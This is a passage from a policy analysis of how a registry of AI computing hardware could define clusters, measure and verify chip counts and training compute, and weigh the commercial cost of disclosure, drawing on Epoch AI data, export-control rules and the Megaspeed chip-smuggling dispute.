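The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill that expired when that Congress ended, used looser wording. It covered "physically co-located machines" with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, "including those connected by" a network faster than 100 gigabits. "Including" suggests that machines on a slower network could count too. This would stop a company from avoiding the rule by slowing its network, but it might also count the machines of unrelated tenants in the same building together.

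Neither the Senate bill nor the 2023 order would count campuses in different places as one cluster. Google's newest network can connect over 134,000 TPU 8t chips directly, according to Gupta and Mugazambi, and its software can join far more. Epoch AI considers clusters that span several campuses uncommon, though developers have demonstrated them below frontier scale. Reinforcement learning should make them easier to build, because the chips that generate answers only occasionally need a fresh copy of the weights.

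People who track data centres already draw cluster boundaries differently. The industry newsletter Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes Google's sites around Omaha, including one across the river in Council Bluffs, as a single cluster of several campuses. Epoch AI lists Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs separately, at about 140,000, 80,000 and 160,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Together they would have been among the ten or so largest sites in its data.

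The boundary of a cluster matters much less if the registry asks for a developer's total capacity, because splitting a cluster in two doesn't change the total. To learn how large a model the developer could train, the registry could ask for the largest number of chips that worked on one job during the reporting period, and which sites they were at. Engineers can answer that from their job records without a legal definition of a cluster.

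### How fast clusters are growing, and who has them

The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest in September 2024 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the largest in May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000. Epoch AI based the trend on only about ten record-holding sites, and when it allowed for errors in its estimates, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

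Growth this fast affects how often developers would have to update an entry. Epoch AI creates a new record for a cluster when its performance rises by more than 20% or when its owner replaces most of the chips. This is more precise than the 2024 registry proposal's "significant changes". But a site growing 3.3-fold a year grows by 20% about every eight weeks, so quarterly updates would probably be more practical.

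In most cases Epoch AI doesn't know what chips a site contains. It estimates the power of the computing equipment, infers the likely chip from what the owner was buying at the time, and calculates the number of chips from the power and chip type. A registry that collected chip types and numbers would replace the weakest steps in this method.

The data are also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that the data centres in its dataset held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The largest sites are the least likely to be missing, so the dataset is more reliable for the size of the largest sites than for any total.

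Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In an older Epoch AI dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, industry's share of computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, as reported in a summary republished by Human Progress. Industry's true share in 2025 may well have been higher, because the dataset covered less than 4% of Google's TPUs and very few of the chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta designed for themselves.

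The companies that develop frontier models are often not the ones that own the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each developer was using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
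| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI is based on the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also makes an estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing and gets 1.64 million, which is close to the capacity-based estimate. The two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000 for the end of 2024, so their agreement for 2025 may be partly luck.

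### Inference capacity

A registry shouldn't classify Google's TPU 8t as a "training chip" and its TPU 8i as an "inference chip", since either can do both jobs. Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google optimised the 8i for post-training as well as serving, which makes sense because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers. A developer can also let researchers use its serving chips at night, when customer demand is lower.

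Some inference capacity is harder to reassign. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models from their own data centres, and the model's developer may be unable to use those chips for research. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models may have used up to a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI's own fleet. For Anthropic, such hosting made up roughly 10% of the total in 2025.

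The number of copies of a model that a fleet can hold depends on memory, not on FLOP/s. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. That fills 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, but only four Rubins, which have 288. A fleet of 100,000 H100s could therefore hold about 7,700 copies. The same capacity in Rubins is about 11,300 chips, which could hold about 2,800 copies. (In practice both would hold fewer, because users' conversations need memory as well.)

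Each copy on the Rubins would do more work, so the number of copies is a poor measure of how much the model can do. Total output is more useful. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, at two operations each per token, and the H100s achieve 10% of their 8-bit speed, the fleet can produce

0.1 × (1.979 × 10²⁰) ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 10⁸ tokens per second.

At 50 tokens per second per task, that is enough for about two million tasks at once, far more than the 7,700 copies. The 10% is an assumption, and a regulator would need the developer's measured figure. Memory bandwidth often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does. The TPU 8i has about a fifth less peak arithmetic speed than the 8t but about a third more memory bandwidth, so converting to H100-equivalents would undervalue the 8i, which is better at serving.

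It is hard to infer from a company's total capacity how it divides its chips among uses. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research and development, whereas research had the larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 research computing went to experiments, not to the final training of released models. A large rise in total capacity could therefore mean bigger models, more experiments or more customers.

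The problem is worse for Google, whose chips also run advertising systems and serve cloud customers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI doesn't know which main use takes the most computing power at the big technology companies. A regulator could ask for chip-hours per quarter in four categories: final training runs, other research, the company's own products and outside customers. Companies would have to make some arbitrary decisions about work that fits two categories, but even rough shares would be more useful than a total.

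### Mistakes to look for in a report

**Planned chips reported as installed.** Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, but none were operating there in April 2026. Epoch AI also notes that clusters can take weeks or months to start operating after the chips are delivered. That delay alone is likely to create a gap between a registry and Nvidia's sales records. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* labels each cluster as operational, not yet operational or decommissioned, and a registry could use the same labels with a date for each.

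A registry can overstate capacity if it doesn't separate the chips a company owns from the chips it uses. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. If both companies report the site's 280,000 H100-equivalents, adding their reports together will count that capacity twice. Attributing all of Google's capacity to Google DeepMind would be a similar error, because much of it is not available to Google DeepMind.

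A power figure can be misread if it doesn't say whether it is a peak or an average, or whether it covers the whole facility or only the computing equipment. A data centre's average draw is typically 60 to 80% of its power capacity, according to Epoch AI, and a whole facility's capacity is 20 to 50% higher than that of its computing equipment. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts referred to whole facilities, Epoch AI would put OpenAI's computing power at just over a million H100-equivalents instead of 1.74 million.

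The date matters just as much. OpenAI grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025. If the growth was steady in percentage terms, its average for the year was about

(1,743,000 − 386,000) ÷ ln(1,743,000 ÷ 386,000) ≈ 900,000.

Someone who used the December figure to estimate the year's total computation would therefore get almost twice the right answer.

Unclear units can inflate a chip count. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, and a GB200 NVL72 rack contains 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that people who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs, but a literal reader could take it to mean 50,000 superchips (100,000 GPUs) or 50,000 racks (3.6 million GPUs). Software lists each Ironwood chip as two devices, so an engineer who reports the device count as the chip count will double the total.

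Upgrades and shared clusters can also lead a registry to count the same chips more than once across entries. If a company adds 50,000 chips to a site and files a new record for the whole site, someone has to mark the old record as replaced. If three registered models were trained on one cluster, its chips will appear in three entries unless the registry lists each cluster once and links the models to it.

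## Who should report, and how a report can be checked

The developer should fill in most of a registry entry, because only the developer knows which computing jobs went into which model. The company that supplies the chips should separately report their type and hours of use, so that officials can compare the two reports. Officials can check the number and location of chips fairly well using invoices, delivery records and site visits, but they can't yet confirm what the chips computed without relying on the developer's records.

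### What each company knows

| Reporter | What it knows | What it may not know | Why it might misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which jobs belong to which model, total training compute, utilisation | Energy use and exact location of rented chips | To stay below a threshold or hide plans from rivals |
| Compute provider | Who pays, which chips they use and for how long | What a job is for, and what the customer rents elsewhere | To keep a large customer |
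| Data-centre operator | Address, power capacity, who rents the space | What the machines do, and who uses them remotely | To keep a tenant |
| Chip maker | How many chips it made and who first bought them | Where the chips went after a resale | To keep selling to a doubtful customer |
| Electricity supplier | Power drawn at the meter | Type, number and users of the chips | Little reason, though its contracts may require secrecy |

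Companies can also overstate their hardware. A developer raising money may prefer to describe the cluster it has ordered rather than the one it already has.

One company often fills several of these roles. Google designs TPUs, runs data centres, rents out chips and trains its own models, so four matching reports about a Google cluster could all come from Google. To check such a company's reports, officials need at least one outside figure, such as the electricity supplier's meter readings or the number of chips TSMC manufactured.

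### Compute providers as intermediaries

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that compute providers take on a role similar to that of banks, which verify their customers' identities and keep records that help governments catch money launderers. Providers would protect the machines, keep records of who used them, verify some of what customers report, and in some cases refuse service to customers who break the rules. A developer with its own data centres would count as its own provider, so it could not avoid these duties by saying it has no customers.

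Providers already have much of the necessary information. They charge for chips by time, so their billing records list the customer, the type of chip and the hours. They also collect basic technical data on how the hardware is running. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably use such data to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much compute a job used, without reading the customer's code or data.

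Billing records alone give a firm upper limit. At its full 8-bit speed, an H100 performs about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²⁶ operations would take at least

10²⁶ ÷ (7.1 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 14 million chip-hours.

A customer that rented fewer H100-hours than that cannot have crossed the usual American threshold on those chips. An official could rule out nearly all of a provider's customers this way and ask questions only about the rest. The official would also need the chips' utilisation to turn the upper limit on compute into an estimate.

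It is harder to tell what kind of work a customer is doing. Pre-training typically keeps thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while inference demand rises and falls with the number of users. But reinforcement learning can look like inference. A customer could also disguise a job, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to such evasion as an unsolved problem.

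Providers can currently verify the type of training data, or whether a customer ran a particular safety test, only if they have direct access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing runs a job in a protected part of the chip that the provider cannot read. It might eventually let the customer prove certain facts about the job without revealing the rest.

No single provider sees all the compute a large developer uses. Anthropic, for example, uses Google's chips as well as SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. Only the regulator can add up the hours from different providers, and this will be much easier if the registry gives each developer an ID number that every provider must include in its reports.

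### Rules on identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a customer-identification rule that would have made cloud companies collect some of this information. According to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024), American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to identify the beneficial owner of every account, meaning the person who ultimately owns or controls it. They would also have had to report any transaction by or for a foreigner that could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks.

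Commerce never finalised the rule, and AGORA's entry for the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* still describes it as proposed. The duty to report AI training came from the 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force. The identity checks come from an earlier order, which President Trump signed in January 2021 (Justia, 2024), so Commerce could probably revive them more easily than the training reports.

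Even if the rule had been finished, it would have done little for a US model registry, because the training reports covered only foreign customers and most of the developers the registry would cover are American. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers also record and validate domestic customers whose compute use reaches the frontier thresholds.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires customer checks in a different way. Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced American chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a company based in China or another restricted country with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That is about 760 H100 chips, at 15,800 units each. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain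 a licence.

Suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't explain, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use until the supplier resolves the doubt, so neither company gains by staying ignorant. A registry could similarly treat a developer's chip-hours as unverified until the compute provider confirms them.

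The checks also extend to the customer's own customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give data centres the information they need, and that the rule doesn't settle whether to add up the capacity sold to separate restricted customers. The legal basis may also be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise that export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity.

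### The dispute over Megaspeed's chips

A chip maker should be a good source for the number of chips a customer has received, but its count can be disputed. American investigators suspect that some of the chips held by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, went to China illegally. Megaspeed denies it, and the number of chips that Nvidia accounted for is still in dispute.

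Megaspeed imported 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records reported by Crypto News Navigator. The US government opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The Commerce and Justice departments disclosed in a joint statement that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* summarises the statement.

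Nvidia also made its own count, sending staff to 12 facilities owned by eight data-centre operators in three countries, and sent the results to the Bureau. In November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. Bloomberg then compared Nvidia's count with trade records and found it 50,000 chips short, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. If Bloomberg started from the same 136,000 GPUs, Nvidia had accounted for only about 86,000.

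When Bloomberg asked about the gap, Nvidia said it had since checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it would not say how many chips that was. Two of the eight operators said they did not have Megaspeed's hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on that.

The "no sell" list did not stop deliveries either. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* reports that the New York Times found, from shipping records, that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia between October 2025 and February 2026. Nvidia has not explained why the deliveries continued. Its chips reached Megaspeed through other hardware companies, which may not have been bound by Nvidia's internal list.

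The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, six linked companies and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba to its trade blacklist. Alibaba said its subsidiary was listed by mistake and had never diverted restricted chips.

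Huang earlier defended Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed by saying the company had "counted every one" of the deployed GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. He was less confident before a Senate committee on 3 December. He said Megaspeed's chips often stayed in boxes for weeks or months, and Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes him as saying, "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". He acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia was still investigating and had no proof that Megaspeed was involved.

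The Justice Department is also investigating. Malaysia's trade ministry never gave Megaspeed's subsidiary a permit for the chips and is checking with customs whether anyone re-exported them, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Megaspeed says Singapore's investigation ended this year without action against the company.

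None of this proves smuggling, since 50,000 chips could well have been in warehouses. But Nvidia's first count was incomplete, and officials would not have learned that from Nvidia. The doubts came from customs records and information from the landlords, and most registry proposals would collect neither. Officials also need to be free to ask companies for information. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Bureau's staff had to send all requests to Nvidia through a senior official or get that official's approval. The Bureau says it enforces the rules strictly as written.

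### Chip registers and location checks

A chip ownership register would list each advanced chip by serial number and record every change of owner. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes such a register the first phase of a proposed international agreement on AI chips. Random audits and chain-of-custody records for each chip would follow, and then security features in the chips themselves.

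A Bloomberg investigation in November 2026 suggests how a register might work. A Shanghai company had pledged a rack of Nvidia GB300 chips as collateral for a $14 million loan, and the loan filing included the rack's serial number. Reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and traced the rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026). Gigabyte says it follows the law. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the rack, and it remains unclear whether the US government had authorised the export.

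With a full register, an official could have looked up the rack's last declared owner. Smugglers would not report their purchases, but the register, unlike a warranty database, would still identify the last company that reported honestly, and that company would have to explain how it lost the chips.

Congress is close to passing a less ambitious measure, the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but Congress still has to vote.

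The requirements may be mild. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the version that a House committee approved 42 to 0 in March did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. It accepted some existing security practices and let Commerce waive parts of the rules. The bill also gave Commerce a year to write rules on reporting unauthorised movements of chips and changes of end user. Those reports would be the closest thing in American law to a register of chip ownership, but they would cover only exported chips.

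The strictest option in the bill is for the chip itself to answer a location signal, or "ping". A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance is

(round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 kilometres per millisecond.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays. The method therefore needs trusted servers fairly close to the approved sites. Each chip also needs a secret key so that no other machine can answer for it.

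In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia never put this in writing.

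Nvidia already sells part of the technology in its Fleet Intelligence software, which collects data from chips on a customer's servers and can estimate their location from network delays. Installation was optional at launch, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the software unlikely to do much against smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It has not disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

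The software covers just over 100,000 GPUs, at most about 1.5% of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its data go first to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Given the Megaspeed dispute, a regulator would do better to receive the chips' signed responses directly.

### Comparing several reports

Comparing reports is the cheapest check, and it needs no new equipment. Suppose a developer reports using 60,000 H100s at one site during the third quarter, while the compute provider's invoices add up to 106 million chip-hours. The quarter has 92 days, or 2,208 hours, so the invoices correspond to an average of

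106,000,000 ÷ 2,208 ≈ 48,000 chips.

The developer seems to have 12,000 more chips than its invoices account for. An official should first ask for monthly figures. If the cluster grew steadily from 36,000 chips to 60,000 over the quarter, its average was 48,000, and the developer reported the number at the end of the quarter. If the invoices were level at 48,000 all quarter, the other 12,000 chips came from another supplier or were never in use.

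Suppose the chip maker's records show 70,000 H100s delivered to the site. The extra 10,000 could be spares, chips waiting for installation, or chips the provider rents to someone else. The provider can list its other uses of the site, and an inspector can look for the spares. If neither explains the difference, the official can ask about a specific number of chips.

Comparing a developer's reported compute hours with its provider's works best when the two companies have opposite reasons to misreport. A developer near a threshold has a reason to report too few hours, but a provider that reports fewer hours than it charged for would contradict its own accounts. The comparison works poorly when one company owns the other or depends on it for most of its income.

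Officials could make the same comparison for the whole market, but the result would be rough. Epoch AI attributes about half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips in 2023–2025 to five large technology companies. The other half came from many smaller buyers, most of which would never appear in a registry of frontier models.

### Comparing chips with electricity

Chips in use need power, and a company can't easily hide a large electricity supply. Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs would need about 270 megawatts at full load, assuming 2 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that American officials became suspicious partly because Megaspeed's imports did not match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed. A Malaysian landlord ended Megaspeed's contract in April 2026 and took back 68.4 megawatts, enough for about 34,000 such GPUs.

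Malaysia plans to make this comparison routine. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Power figures are better for catching exaggerated claims than for finding hidden chips. A site with 20 megawatts cannot be running 100,000 H100s. But chips still in their boxes use no electricity, so a low meter reading is as consistent with Nvidia's explanation about warehouses as with smuggling.

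Officials also need to know the chip type. A 100-megawatt site filled with Rubin chips would have the 8-bit computing capacity of about 350,000 H100s, but the same site could power only about 71,000 actual H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each.

### Inspections and licensed auditors

An inspector doesn't have to open every box. The important thing is to choose serial numbers at random from the seller's delivery records, not from the machines that the customer offers to show. If a fraction f of the delivered chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one missing chip is

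1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had been missing, the missing fraction f would be about 0.37, and a sample of ten would have included a missing chip 99% of the time. If only 5% were missing, an inspector would need to look for about 60 chips to have a 95% chance of discovering that one was missing. The formula assumes that the customer has to show the inspector any chip they name, whether it is in a warehouse or a running server.

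Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text of the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, which would give a company time to move equipment before inspectors arrive. Commerce could presumably still order surprise visits, but the text doesn't require them.

Chips can also be removed after an inspection. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises a December 2025 report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used chips that others had installed abroad, dismantled once they passed inspection, and shipped to China. The allegation remains unproven. An inspector can guard against such removals by returning unannounced and looking for the same serial numbers.

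A government also can't normally inspect a private data centre abroad unless the owner or the host country agrees. A draft US export rule would have required buyers of larger numbers of chips to accept on-site inspections by American officials, but the Commerce Department withdrew it in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

For a domestic registry, licensed private auditors could do much of the checking, as some of the state and federal bills already provide for safety audits. They could read a developer's job records and invoices on site and tell the agency only whether the reported figures are right, so the agency would not have to store the records. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres could also receive continuous, anonymised reports on how the chips are used, and that inspection findings should match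 those reports.

An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The regulator could reduce that problem by assigning the auditors itself and withdrawing the licence of any that approve false figures.

### Proof from the chips themselves

Attestation lets an inspector check a chip's signature instead of relying on a company's word. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the computer verifies the signature with the matching public key from the manufacturer. A valid signature proves that a genuine chip with that identity is responding.

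Fleet Intelligence includes attestation for Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and can confirm that the configuration is intact, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The older Hopper chips, including the H100, can run the software but do not support attestation. TecnoAndroid also points out that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it, because the user may be in another country.

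To verify a training run, an inspector would also need evidence of what the chips computed. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to get it in the 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* The scheme has several steps:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if the weights changed.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the weights.
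3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
4. The developer shows where each fingerprint belongs in the declared run, and inspectors repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the record is genuine.

A fingerprint that matches no declared run would be evidence of hidden training. The sampling formula applies here too, so inspectors could detect a large secret run by checking fairly few chips. But governments would also have to track the chips from the factory, because otherwise a developer could train on chips that no inspector knows about.

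Belfield describes a simpler check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. If a chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

Researchers have since built parts of Shavit's scheme. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud used small language models to test ways of checking a developer's training record. Repeating the same training steps on different hardware gives slightly different weights, so inspectors have to accept near matches without letting forgeries through. Nvidia's attestation and location software supplies some of the chip tracking, but its announced features don't include saving fingerprints of the weights.

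Later work relies less on the chips' own security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for countries to check one another's large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A country that distrusts American chips might accept a monitoring device that both sides had inspected. But many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them.

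A domestic registry needs less equipment to check reports than a treaty would, because a government can subpoena records, question employees under oath and punish false statements. Countries that sign a treaty usually cannot do these things to one another.

### Which fields officials can check

| Field | Checks available now | What new equipment could add | What rests on trust and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
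| Compute provider | Contracts and invoices | Little | That the developer has named every provider |
| Chip types and numbers | Delivery records, invoices, random inspections | Continuous counts through attestation | Chips bought through undeclared resellers |
| Compute capacity | Calculation from chip types and numbers | Same as for chip numbers | Same as for chip numbers |
| Location | Site visits and the landlord's confirmation | Location checks between visits | Movements of chips that cannot answer a check |
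| Training compute | Upper limit from chip-hours, and an audit of job records | Independent proof of what the chips computed | Which jobs the developer counted |
| Shares for training, research and inference | Rough patterns in the provider's data | More reliable classification of jobs | Most of the answer |
| Planned capacity | Chip orders and power contracts | Nothing | Whether the company intends to carry out the plan |

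Penalties matter most for the fields that officials cannot check. The July FRONTIER Act's fine for a false registration statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is at most about 1% of the yearly AI spending of any company that has to register, so a developer that wanted to hide a training run might accept the fine. Larger fines would help, as would requiring a named executive to sign the figures and protecting employees who expose false ones.

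## What disclosure can cost a company

How much disclosing a hardware fact harms a company depends mostly on how old the fact is and who reads it. A developer loses little if a government learns in confidence how many chip-hours last year's model took, but it could lose a lot if a rival learns how many chips it has free this month. The largest developers publish almost none of these facts. American and European law already give a confidential registry fairly good ways to keep them secret.

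### What outsiders could learn

DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 and, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour, estimated a training cost of $5.6 million. A rival could use such a figure to judge how far DeepSeek could cut its prices, and a large customer could use it to negotiate a discount. In January 2025, many investors took DeepSeek's low costs as a sign that developers would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. DeepSeek had warned that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, so it was not the full cost of building a frontier model.

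Most of what a company spends on a model can go on things other than the final training run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes IBM's estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, of which $2 million went on the final pre-training run. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, estimated that its own model cost $7–8 million, including $6 million for computing. A rival who knew only the smaller figure for each company would underestimate IBM's total spending by a factor of five but come fairly close for Writer.

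A reader who can estimate a model's total compute can also use its chip-hours to work out how efficient the developer is. A rival would not learn the developer's methods, but would learn that higher efficiency is possible. This is useful because engineers who know that somebody reaches 45% utilisation on the same chip will stop treating 35% as the limit.

The mix of chip types matters more to suppliers than to rivals. If a developer reports that 95% of its chips come from Nvidia, Nvidia's salespeople know the developer can't easily switch suppliers, because moving a training system to another chip requires rewriting and retesting a lot of software. A growing share of Google or Amazon chips would weaken Nvidia's position in the next negotiation.

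For Chinese developers, disclosing the mix of chips they use is also politically sensitive. News reports say DeepSeek trained its V4 model on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but DeepSeek has not disclosed any training on Huawei chips in its model cards or technical reports, according to *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). If it disclosed using both, American officials might ask where the Nvidia chips came from, and Chinese officials might ask why it still needs them.

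Dates can reveal a release schedule. Suppose a developer reports that 100,000 chips started work on a single job in January. If its last model took three months of pre-training and four months of post-training and testing, a rival can expect the next one around August and hurry its own release.

A developer's current spare capacity is probably the most sensitive fact it could disclose. A developer whose serving chips are 95% busy at peak times can't take on many new customers. A rival that knew this and had spare chips could cut prices then, and a compute provider could charge the developer more for emergency capacity.

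The durations in this table are rough judgements.

| Fact | Who could use it | What they could learn | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute of a released model | Rivals | Rough scale of the effort | Months |
| Chip-hours of a released model | Rivals, customers, investors | Training cost, and efficiency if they know the total compute | About a year |
| Current capacity and how busy it is | Rivals, compute providers | Whether the company can serve more customers | Months |
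| Start of a large training run | Rivals | Likely release date | Until the release |
| Planned capacity | Rivals, suppliers | What the company will need to buy, and when | Until the chips are running |
| Mix of chip types | Chip makers, investors | How easily the company could change supplier | One to three years |
| Contract prices and terms | Suppliers, rivals | What the company pays and when it can leave | The life of the contract, often several years |

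Capacity figures go out of date fastest. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had about four and a half times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, so a rival relying on the older figure would have greatly underestimated it. A registry could publish such figures a year late with little harm to the company. Delay protects contract terms much less, and it does little to protect a data centre's address, which stays the same for decades, though disclosing an address is mainly a security risk.

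### What companies publish

OpenAI used to publish some of these facts. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the total training compute, about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and named the chip, Nvidia's V100. The GPT-4 report of March 2023 left out the hardware, the training compute and the model's size. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Competition is a believable reason for withholding hardware facts, but safety is a weaker one, because a chip count would help someone trying to build a dangerous model much less than a description of the training method would.

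Meta and DeepSeek have been more open, and both have published chip-hours for their main models. Meta's model card for Llama 4 gives 7.38 million H100 hours, although Meta did not issue a technical report for that model, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out. The card also estimates emissions from training at 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A reader could have worked out the chip-hours from that figure alone. At 0.38 tonnes per megawatt-hour, roughly the average for the US grid, and 700 watts per H100,

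1,999 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 5,260 megawatt-hours, and 5,260,000 kilowatt-hours ÷ 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 7.5 million hours.

A company that wants to keep its chip-hours secret therefore also has to be careful with its environmental figures.

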